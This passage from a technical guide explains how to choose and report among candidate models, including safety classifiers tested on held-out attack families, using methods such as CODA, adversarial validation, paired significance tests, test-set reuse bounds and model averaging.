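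A shifted validation set can also rank models in the wrong order. On I-RAVEN, a set of abstract visual puzzles, a DenseNet-201 network averaged 80.9% on the shifted validation set and a ConvNeXt-small averaged 68.7%. On the test, DenseNet-201 scored 25.3% and ConvNeXt-small scored 68.8%. The shifted validation set contained only one held-out combination of attributes, and accuracy on that combination may not predict accuracy on the others.

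### Worst-group accuracy

A developer with no shifted data can divide the ID validation set into groups and choose the candidate whose weakest group scores highest. Averages can hide large differences between groups. One land-use classifier in WILDS scored 55.3% on satellite images of the Americas and 32.8% on images of Africa. Kay and colleagues found that their most accurate candidate for detecting toxic comments was right on 98% of the majority class but only 54% of the minority class.

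Choosing the model with the best worst-group accuracy helps against an attack if the groups match what the attack exploits. Grouping reviews by product wouldn't reveal a model that counts unpleasant words, but separating positive reviews with unpleasant words from those without would. Koh and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to tune their models for toxic comments, but they don't report which models they would have chosen by overall accuracy, so their results don't measure the benefit.

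When groups are small, worst-group accuracy can make a sound candidate look weak. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low, for the same reason that the winner's validation score tends to be too high. If a candidate's true accuracy were 80% in each of ten groups of 100 examples, its measured worst-group accuracy would average about 74%.

### Labelling a few target examples

If the developer can collect inputs from the target distribution, labelling some of them gives the most direct comparison. Suppose candidates A and B score 70% and 74% on a two-class task. Only B is right on 12% of inputs, only A is right on 8%, and they agree on the other 80%. If the developer labels 100 randomly chosen inputs, B scores higher than A about 78% of the time. If the developer instead labels 100 inputs on which the two disagree, B scores higher about 97% of the time. But the scores on those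 inputs aren't a fair estimate of either candidate's overall accuracy.

Kay and colleagues extend this idea to many candidates with a method called CODA. It begins without labels, by combining the candidates' predictions into a consensus answer for each input. It then compares each candidate with the consensus to get a first estimate of how often that candidate confuses one class with another. CODA uses these estimates to calculate the probability that each candidate is the best.

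It then works out which label would tell it most. For an unlabelled input x, the expected information gain is

H(P) − Σ over classes c of π(c | x) × H(P after learning that x belongs to c).

P is the set of probabilities that each candidate is the best, H is the entropy of P (a measure of uncertainty), and π(c | x) is the estimated probability that x belongs to class c. A person labels the input that has the largest expected gain, CODA updates its estimates, and the process repeats.

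CODA had lower regret over the first 100 labels than five other methods on 18 of 26 tasks. On over half the tasks, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best, and on over 80% it needed fewer than 100. Kay and colleagues report that it needed over 70% fewer labels than the previous leading method.

The table shows average regret over 12 of those tasks, in which models trained on one style of image, such as sketches, had to recognise objects in another, such as photographs.

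| Selection method | Target labels | Mean regret (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ID validation | 0 | 2.4 |
| CODA, consensus only | 0 | 1.1 |
| Random sample | 50 | 2.0 |
| CODA | 50 | 1.1 |
| Random sample | 100 | 1.3 |
| CODA | 100 | 0.6 |

Most of CODA's advantage here comes from the consensus, and the first 50 labels add almost nothing on average. On the WILDS tissue slides, however, the consensus had a regret of 11.3 points, against 4.3 for ID validation. After 50 labels, both CODA and random sampling had reduced regret to about half a point. Such a large benefit isn't typical, since Kay and colleagues selected the WILDS tasks because ordinary validation did badly on them.

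CODA can also fail badly. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, its choice was 0.4 points below the best model after 50 labels but 56 points below after 100. It had switched to a model that gives every sentence the same label, because its estimate of the balance between the two classes was more even than the true balance.

Nobody has shown that CODA works on adversarial examples. It starts from the models' consensus, which may often be wrong on inputs chosen because models get them wrong. A developer with a pool of such inputs should probably start with a random sample and check whether CODA's choice agrees with it.

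### Adversarial validation

In adversarial validation, the developer trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. This requires no task labels and, despite the name, involves no attack. If the classifier does no better than chance, the two sets look alike and ordinary validation is a reasonable choice. Otherwise, the developer can build the validation set from the labelled examples that the classifier scores as most similar to test inputs.

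A related method keeps the whole validation set but gives more weight to the test-like examples. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of training and test inputs, an example with probability p of coming from the test set gets weight p/(1 − p). The weighted score estimates test accuracy correctly if the probabilities are accurate, the validation data cover every kind of test input, and the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed.

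A few examples can get nearly all the weight. If 980 of 1,000 validation examples get a weight of 0.1 and the other 20 get 45.1, the weighted score is about as noisy as a score on 25 equally weighted examples.

Kay and colleagues tested one such method, deep embedded validation. On the same 12 image tasks, its average regret was 17.5 points, far worse than the 2.4 points for unweighted ID validation. They don't say why, but a few heavily weighted examples could produce errors of that size.

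For adversarial data, the classifier is more useful as a warning than as a way to choose. If it separates the two sets almost perfectly, there may be no validation examples that resemble the attacks. It may also have learned something irrelevant, such as length or formatting. This could easily happen with the malicious-prompt datasets described earlier, because their sources were easy to recognise. If the classifier can't separate the sets, validation may still be unsafe, because inputs that look alike can have different labels.

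### Choosing on the adversarial test itself

A developer who has found ID validation unreliable can also go wrong by choosing whichever candidate does best on the adversarial test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) shows how this happened with VQA-CP, a test of systems that answer questions about images. Its makers rearranged an existing dataset so that the usual answer to each type of question differed between training and test. For example, the usual answer might be "yes" in training and "no" in the test. They provided no validation set, so most researchers chose their models on the test set.

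Teney, Kafle and colleagues showed what a high score on VQA-CP could mean by writing a program that does not use the image. It counts how often each answer followed each type of question in training, then picks answers at random, favouring the rare ones. It scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on questions about numbers, higher than any published method in their comparison, but got almost none of the other questions right.

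They also trained a more realistic model with a penalty that discourages it from answering without evidence from the image. A setting called λ controls the penalty's strength.

| Model | ID accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Test accuracy, "other" questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.7 | 38.8 | 44.0 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 46.0 |
| Penalty, λ = 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 44.2 |

Someone choosing on overall test accuracy would take λ = 12 and gain about four points over λ = 5. But λ = 12 is five points worse on ID data and almost two points worse on the "other" questions, which are hard to answer by guessing. Its lead comes from yes/no and number questions, where a model can score well by reversing the pattern in its training data.

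Researchers usually measured in-distribution (ID) accuracy by retraining the method on the original, more balanced dataset, which understated the loss in accuracy. Measured this way, the λ = 12 version was only 2.7 points worse than the ordinary model, but it was 10.5 points worse when tested without retraining on ID data from VQA-CP itself. Teney, Kafle and colleagues therefore recommend holding out 8,000 training questions and testing the same trained model on both ID and out-of-distribution data.

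An adversarial test can have a similar bias. If it contains only disguised harmful requests, it favours a classifier that flags anything unusual. A developer who uses the test to choose a model will also need fresh attacks to measure how good the chosen model is.

### A rotation over four attack families

Leaving attack families out of training works the same way as leaving out sources. Suppose a developer has three recipes for a safety classifier and examples from four attack families: rewording, role-play, encoded text and long conversations. They train each recipe four times, leaving out a different family each time, and test it on the family left out. That takes 12 training runs, plus one more to retrain the chosen recipe on all four families. The invented figures below show the share of inputs, including harmless ones, classified correctly.

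| Accuracy (%) | Recipe P | Recipe Q | Recipe R |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples from families used in training | 95 | 91 | 93 |
| Rewording left out | 88 | 80 | 85 |
| Role-play left out | 62 | 70 | 75 |
| Encoded text left out | 35 | 66 | 50 |
| Long conversations left out | 75 | 72 | 82 |
| Average when left out | 65 | 72 | 73 |

A developer who validates on new examples of familiar attacks would choose P, which has the lowest average on unfamiliar ones. P may have learned to recognise the wording or format of the three families rather than the harm in the request. The image classifier with the best in-distribution robustness in *OODRobustBench* was similarly weak against unfamiliar attacks.

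R's one-point lead over Q on the left-out families is no reason to prefer R. The gap between them varies so much from family to family that its average has a standard error of about 5.8 points. More examples per family wouldn't help much, because the number of families limits the precision.

The spread of the errors matters too. *Finding lost DG* uses a standard inequality to show that, at least 90% of the time, the error on a new source is no more than three standard deviations above the average error. If the four families gave the true mean and spread, this limit would be about 46% for Q and 75% for R. R's limit is higher because it did so badly on encoded text. Four families are too few to estimate these limits accurately, but they show that R's results are less predictable.

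Li and colleagues found that the regularisation strength best for the average left-out source was also close to the best for the worst one. But they were tuning one setting of a linear classifier, and recipes can differ in which attacks they resist, as Q and R do here.

All of these calculations treat a new attack family as a random draw from the same population as the old ones, but attackers keep trying until something works against the deployed classifier. The next family they use will therefore probably be harder for that classifier than the average left-out family.

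If the candidates are finished models that trained on no attacks, the developer can run the rotation without retraining. They leave out each of the four families in turn, choose the model with the best average on the other three, and test it on the one left out. Suppose three finished models had the same left-out scores as P, Q and R. The developer would choose R when encoded text is left out and Q in the other three cases. The chosen model is never the best on the left-out family, and the average regret is about 9.8 points. A developer who got this result would know that their known attacks are a poor basis for choosing among these candidates and that they need a wider range of attacks before relying on the ranking.

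## How should the final choice be made and reported?

Even with suitable selection data, the developer has to pick one model using two scores for each candidate. Reasonable rules for combining the scores can lead to different choices, so the developer should settle on a rule before seeing any results.

### A procedure

1. State what inputs the model will receive in deployment and what each kind of error costs. A safety classifier needs separate costs for missed attacks and false alarms, because a low FNR may only reflect a high FPR.
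2. Fix the list of candidates and write down the selection rule, including how to break ties.
3. Score every candidate on ID validation data and on adversarial development data, meaning attack examples set aside for choosing a model.
4. Drop candidates below a floor, the lowest validation score that the deployment can accept.
5. Treat differences that could easily be noise as ties.
6. Apply the rule and keep the top two or three candidates as finalists.
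7. Attack the finalists afresh, with equal effort on each, and choose one.
8. Test the chosen model once on sealed data, both ID and adversarial, that nobody has used before.

The list in step 2 should include every variant the developer intends to try, even those that require no retraining. Different wordings of a model's instructions count as separate candidates because they can produce very different results. Fomin tested four wordings for a language model that screens prompts. With one, the model detected 11% of indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. With another, it detected 93% and flagged 18.9%.

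In step 3, each candidate's lowest score across the attack families is safer to use than its average. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* found that defences against swapped or slightly altered words don't reliably protect against inserted content, and vice versa.

### Five candidates, four possible choices

Suppose the developer has 2,000 validation examples and five candidates.

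| Candidate | Validation accuracy (%) | Accuracy on worst adversarial development family (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94.1 | 61 |
| B | 93.9 | 74 |
| C | 93.6 | 70 |
| D | 92.0 | 81 |
| E | 90.5 | 83 |

The standard error of A's validation score is √(0.941 × 0.059/2,000), or 0.53 points. B and C are therefore within one standard error of the top score, C only just. Four plausible rules give four different choices:

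| Rule | Choice | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Highest validation score | A | Attacks are too rare or too harmless to matter |
| Best adversarial score within one standard error of the top validation score | B | Ordinary accuracy comes first, and robustness only settles near-ties |
| Best adversarial score with at least 92% on validation | D | Ordinary accuracy above 92% has no further value |
| Highest adversarial score | E | Ordinary accuracy doesn't matter |

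A weighted score shows what each choice implies about costs. Let w be the weight on adversarial accuracy, so that

score = (1 − w) × validation accuracy + w × adversarial accuracy.

A has the highest score if w is below 1.5%, B if it is between 1.5% and 21%, D between 21% and 43%, and E above 43%. C never has the highest score, because B beats it on both tests.

The weight follows from step 1. If a share q of inputs are attacks, and an error on an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, then

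w = kq/(1 − q + kq).

If attacks make up 1% of inputs and k = 30, w is about 23% and D is the best choice. With equal costs, w is 1% and A is narrowly ahead of B. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes all attacks come from the worst family.

Developers often find it easier to agree on a floor than on a cost ratio, but the floor should be based on what the deployment needs. If developers set it after seeing the table, they can adjust it to select any of the four models with the highest validation scores except C.

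### Noise around the floor and the margin

D's measured accuracy, 92.0%, is exactly at the floor. If its true accuracy is the same, D would fall below the floor on about half of new validation sets of this size. The developer therefore has to decide in advance how to treat candidates that are not clearly above or below the floor. They could drop only candidates that are clearly below it, which keeps D and removes E, or keep only those that are clearly above it, which removes both.

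A less obvious problem with the one-standard-error rule is that its margin depends on the size of the validation set. If the developer got the same scores on 20,000 examples, the standard error would be 0.17 points, B would fall just outside the margin, and the rule would select A. With 100 examples, the standard error would be 2.4 points, and the rule would select D. But the amount of ordinary accuracy worth giving up for 13 or 20 points of robustness doesn't depend on the size of the validation set. It is better to state that amount directly, for example "up to half a point", and to use a statistical test only to judge whether a difference is real.

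### Why a paired test is better

To compare A and C, the developer needs the uncertainty of the difference between their scores, which the standard error of A's score alone doesn't give. Because both models answered the same examples, that uncertainty depends on how often exactly one of them is right.

A has ten more correct answers than C out of 2,000. Here are two ways this could happen:

| | Only A right | Only C right | Standard error of the difference (points) | p-value |
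|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models make nearly the same errors | 12 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Models make different errors | 80 | 70 | 0.61 | about 0.4 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which ignores the examples on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the models were equally accurate, each remaining example would be equally likely to favour either one. In the first case A is probably better than C, although they tie under the one-standard-error rule. In the second case the gap could easily be due to chance.

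The gap between A and D is 42 examples. Even if the two models never made the same error, the p-value would be only about 0.01. D therefore isn't tied with A on validation, and a developer who picks D gives up some ordinary accuracy for robustness.

The same test applies to the adversarial scores, as long as the developer compares candidates on the same family. Suppose the worst family is the same for every candidate and has 400 examples. D's seven-point lead over B is significant at the 5% level no matter how their errors overlap. E's two-point lead over D is only eight examples. If E alone is right on 24 and D alone on 16, the p-value is about 0.27. A developer who ranks by adversarial score but treats such a gap as a tie could reasonably choose D over E, since D is 1.5 points ahead on validation.

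Finding no significant difference between two candidates doesn't show that they are equal, and on a small test set nearly all comparisons will find none. The significance test also compares only the finished models, not their training recipes.

### Attacking the finalists

B and D are the finalists under the 92% floor. Their development scores come from a fixed set of examples, and the winner's curse has probably raised both a little. A fresh attack on each gives a fairer comparison if both attacks start from the same inputs and use the same budget. Attack success rates alone may not be enough. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that models with similar rates can differ in how much computation an attacker needs.

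Suppose that after a fresh attack on 300 inputs, B still classifies 66% correctly and D 64%. The gap is six inputs, and if the two models differ on 60, the p-value is about 0.5. D no longer has the seven-point lead it had on the development set, perhaps because its strengths were specific to those examples. The developer therefore applies their tie-break rule, and if ties go to the model with the higher validation accuracy, they choose B.

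The fresh attack also has to be strong enough to expose failures. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) followed image classifiers during a low-compute form of adversarial training that uses one-step attacks. When the models suddenly lost most of their robustness, their accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, while a ten-step attack exposed the failure. A developer who selected checkpoints using the three-step attack would have kept the wrong one.

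### How reuse wears out a test set

The fresh attack helped to decide between B and D, so it can't also provide an unbiased final score. The sealed data is reserved for that. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) cites a 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues for the general warning that researchers can overfit a held-out set if they keep adapting their choices to it.

As an extreme example, suppose a developer has 401 classifiers that guess at random on a two-class task. The developer scores them all on the same 2,000 held-out examples, reverses the answers of those that score below 50%, and combines all 401 by majority vote. The vote will score about 64% on those examples and 50% on new ones. Each classifier's score revealed a little about the correct labels of the held-out examples, and the vote combined that information.

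A standard bound shows how much the order of events matters. If the developer fixes N models in advance and tests them on n examples, then with 95% probability every measured accuracy is within

√(ln(40N)/(2n))

of the true one. With 2,000 examples, this is 3.0 points for one model, 3.6 for five and 4.6 for 100. Testing a few more models costs little as long as nobody uses the results to design new ones.

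If the developer builds each new model after seeing the last score, N has to include every model they might have built for any possible sequence of scores. If they see exact scores for 20 models in a row, the bound grows to 19 points. If they learn only whether each model passed a fixed mark, far fewer sequences of results are possible, and the bound is 6.6 points. These are worst-case limits, and the real damage is usually much smaller, as Recht and colleagues' re-collected ImageNet test suggests.

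Several precautions follow from this:

- Someone other than the developer should hold the sealed data and log every use.
- If the developer must test repeatedly, they should receive a pass or fail instead of an exact score.
- The sealed adversarial data should include at least one attack family that is absent from the development data.
- If the chosen model fails, the sealed data become development data. The developer can't simply try the runner-up on the same examples and report its score as if it were the first attempt.

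### Averaging models instead of picking one

Sometimes the developer doesn't have to pick a single candidate. *Ensemble of Averages* (Arpit, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied two alternatives, weight averages and ensembles, on five DomainBed datasets. A weight average is a single network whose weights are the mean of the weights at successive steps of a training run. An ensemble runs several networks and averages their outputs.

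They were responding to the same problem that the five candidates illustrate. For two of the datasets, they compared independently trained runs with different seeds and hyperparameters, and found a poor rank correlation between in-distribution validation accuracy and accuracy on the unseen source. They conclude that validation can't reliably pick one model from such a pool. The individual correlations are very noisy, though, because there were only six runs per test source.

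Weight averaging didn't fix the ranking between runs, but it usually helped choose a checkpoint within one run. The rank correlation between validation and test accuracy rose for 19 of the 22 test sources, in one case from 0.12 to 0.83. In another case it fell from 0.09 to −0.38.

Averaging also raised accuracy. With the same starting network, mean accuracy on unseen sources was 64.0% for single models, 66.5% for weight averages, 66.8% for ensembles of six ordinary models, and 68.0% for ensembles of six weight averages. A weight average takes no more compute to run than a single model, whereas an ensemble of six takes about six times as much.

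Arpit and colleagues explain the benefit of ensembles with an equation that splits the expected loss of a single model into two parts:

average loss of single models = loss of the ensemble + average disagreement with the ensemble.

Loss here means cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors most, and the ensemble averages the models' raw outputs before converting them into probabilities. Disagreement can't be negative, so the ensemble's loss is never higher than its members' average loss on any set of inputs, including adversarial ones. The best member may still have a lower loss than the ensemble. The equation also doesn't apply to accuracy. If A, B and C all rely on the same shortcut, a majority vote of the five candidates will repeat their error even when D and E are right.

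### Does averaging help on adversarial data?

Arpit and colleagues tested only natural shifts. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (Buades and Lisani, 2026) provides some evidence on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Buades and Lisani tried several ways of combining the weights of a pretrained CLIP model and two versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet, all without further training.

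| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 63.3 | 31.8 |
| Better of the two fine-tuned models | 78.4 | 25.0 |
| Average of the two fine-tuned models | 79.0 | 26.0 |
| Model Stock, a fixed formula that mixes in pretrained weights | 79.7 | 32.4 |
| Search guided by ImageNet validation | 79.5 | 30.6 |
| Search guided by ImageNet-A validation | 76.4 | 35.7 |
| Search guided by validation on sketches | 77.2 | 35.7 |

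Averaging the two fine-tuned models gained only about one point on ImageNet-A, which could be noise, since the test used about 6,000 photographs and the paper gives no error bars. Mixing in the pretrained weights helped much more, probably because fine-tuning had damaged some of the pretrained model's robustness.

The last three rows use the same search with different validation data. Validating on a sample of ImageNet-A instead of on ImageNet raised accuracy on the rest of ImageNet-A by five points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by three. Validating on sketches did just as well on ImageNet-A without using any of its photographs. The choice of validation data therefore matters for averaged models too. These results come from one architecture and one pair of fine-tuned models, and nobody attacked the merged models directly.

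Pan reports that, within 100 training batches, one model's clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while its accuracy under an actual ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%. A developer choosing between those two checkpoints on clean accuracy would pick the later one, which is far less robust to the attack. Over the same period, a moving average of the weights stayed at 44% to 46% accuracy under attack.

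In 4 of 11 published CIFAR-10 runs with this collapse, the average also collapsed, between 6 and 24 epochs later. Pan's remedy is to reset the model to its average whenever robustness on validation data drops. This worked in every run with a training method designed for it, but failed with the simplest one-step training. It also requires the developer to attack the validation data regularly, so averaging doesn't remove the need for adversarial validation.

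Ensembles may help safety classifiers as well. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) fine-tuned nine copies of a small detector on different datasets of malicious prompts and combined their predictions. Results generally improved with more members, and most of the gain came with the first five. Because each member was trained on different attacks, some of the improvement probably came from wider training data rather than averaging.

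*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that averaging the weights of separately pretrained models gave nearly random results, while averaging worked when the models continued training from a shared starting point. A developer could therefore average A to E only if they had the same architecture and started from the same pretrained weights, a restriction that doesn't apply to ensembles. For developers with just one fine-tuned model, *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) proposes adjusting that model's weights to recover much of the same benefit, though its image tests cover only natural shifts.

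A developer interested in averaging should add the weight average or ensemble to the candidates in step 2 and test it like the others.

### How the checkpoint rule changes a comparison

Published comparisons also depend on selection rules, some of which readers may not notice. Moon and colleagues audited software that detects intruders by analysing how programs, files and network connections on a computer interact. Four of the released implementations they inspected used labels from the test data to choose a checkpoint, a threshold or a set of models.

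One study trained two detectors, Orthrus and Velox, 40 times each on data from each of two monitored computers. It then changed only the rule for choosing among seven checkpoints per run. The score runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how many attack campaigns a detector finds at different levels of precision.

| Checkpoint rule | Orthrus, first computer | Velox, first computer | Orthrus, second computer | Velox, second computer |
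|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest test score | 0.526 | 0.334 | 0.565 | 0.755 |
| Final checkpoint | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.274 | 0.423 |
| Lowest validation loss on harmless activity | 0.297 | 0.168 | 0.277 | 0.447 |

Using the final checkpoint instead of the one with the best test score shrinks Orthrus's lead on the first computer from 0.19 to 0.10, and Velox's lead on the second from 0.19 to 0.15. Choosing the checkpoint on the test data exaggerated the scores and the gaps here, but it didn't change which detector did better on either computer.

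Moon and colleagues also checked whether the test labels had simply identified a better time to stop training. They chose each run's checkpoint using the average test scores of the other 39 runs. The results were close to those of the final checkpoint and 0.12 to 0.33 below the test-selected scores. Most of the advantage therefore came from matching the checkpoint to each run's own test result, which a developer can't do before deployment.

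In a smaller comparison with simpler input features, the rule for choosing a checkpoint mattered more. Choosing by validation loss put a graph-network detector far ahead of a linear one, but at the final checkpoint the linear detector was slightly ahead. Moon and colleagues don't call this a reversal, because the difference was small and there were only ten runs of each. The linear detector also had a software bug that gave it unintended information. Still, a reader who saw only the validation-loss result would have thought the graph network was much better.

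### What to report

Moon and colleagues recommend declaring the selection procedure before the test and reporting the number of runs with their mean, range and uncertainty. They consider it insufficient to report only the best of several runs. When a model is chosen from several candidates, readers also need to know how it compares with the others. The table shows such a report for the five-candidate example, with invented results for the sealed test.

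| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule, fixed before testing | At least 92.0% measured validation accuracy, then best worst-family score; ties go to higher validation accuracy |
| Number of candidates | Five, each with one seed and one threshold |
| Spread of development scores | Validation 90.5% to 94.1%; worst adversarial family 61% to 83% |
| Finalists after fresh attack | B 66%, D 64%, on the same 300 inputs with the same budget |
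| Choice | B |
| Sealed test of B | ID 93.7%; adversarial 62% |
| Regret against the oracle | 4 points (E scored 66%) |
| Regret among candidates above the floor | 3 points (D scored 65%) |
| Target models of the adversarial data | Three outside models, none related to a candidate |
| Uses of the sealed data | One, after the choice was final |

Once the developer has committed to B, they can safely run all five candidates on the sealed data to calculate regret, as long as they don't change their choice afterwards. The two regret figures show that one of the four points comes from the floor, which excluded E, and the other three come from choosing B over D.

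The report should also give an interval for the regret. If the sealed adversarial set has 400 examples, and exactly one of B and E is right on 100 of them, the 95% interval for the four-point gap runs from about −1 to 9 points. B may be as robust as E, or much less robust. A reader who saw only B's 62% could not tell that E had been an option.
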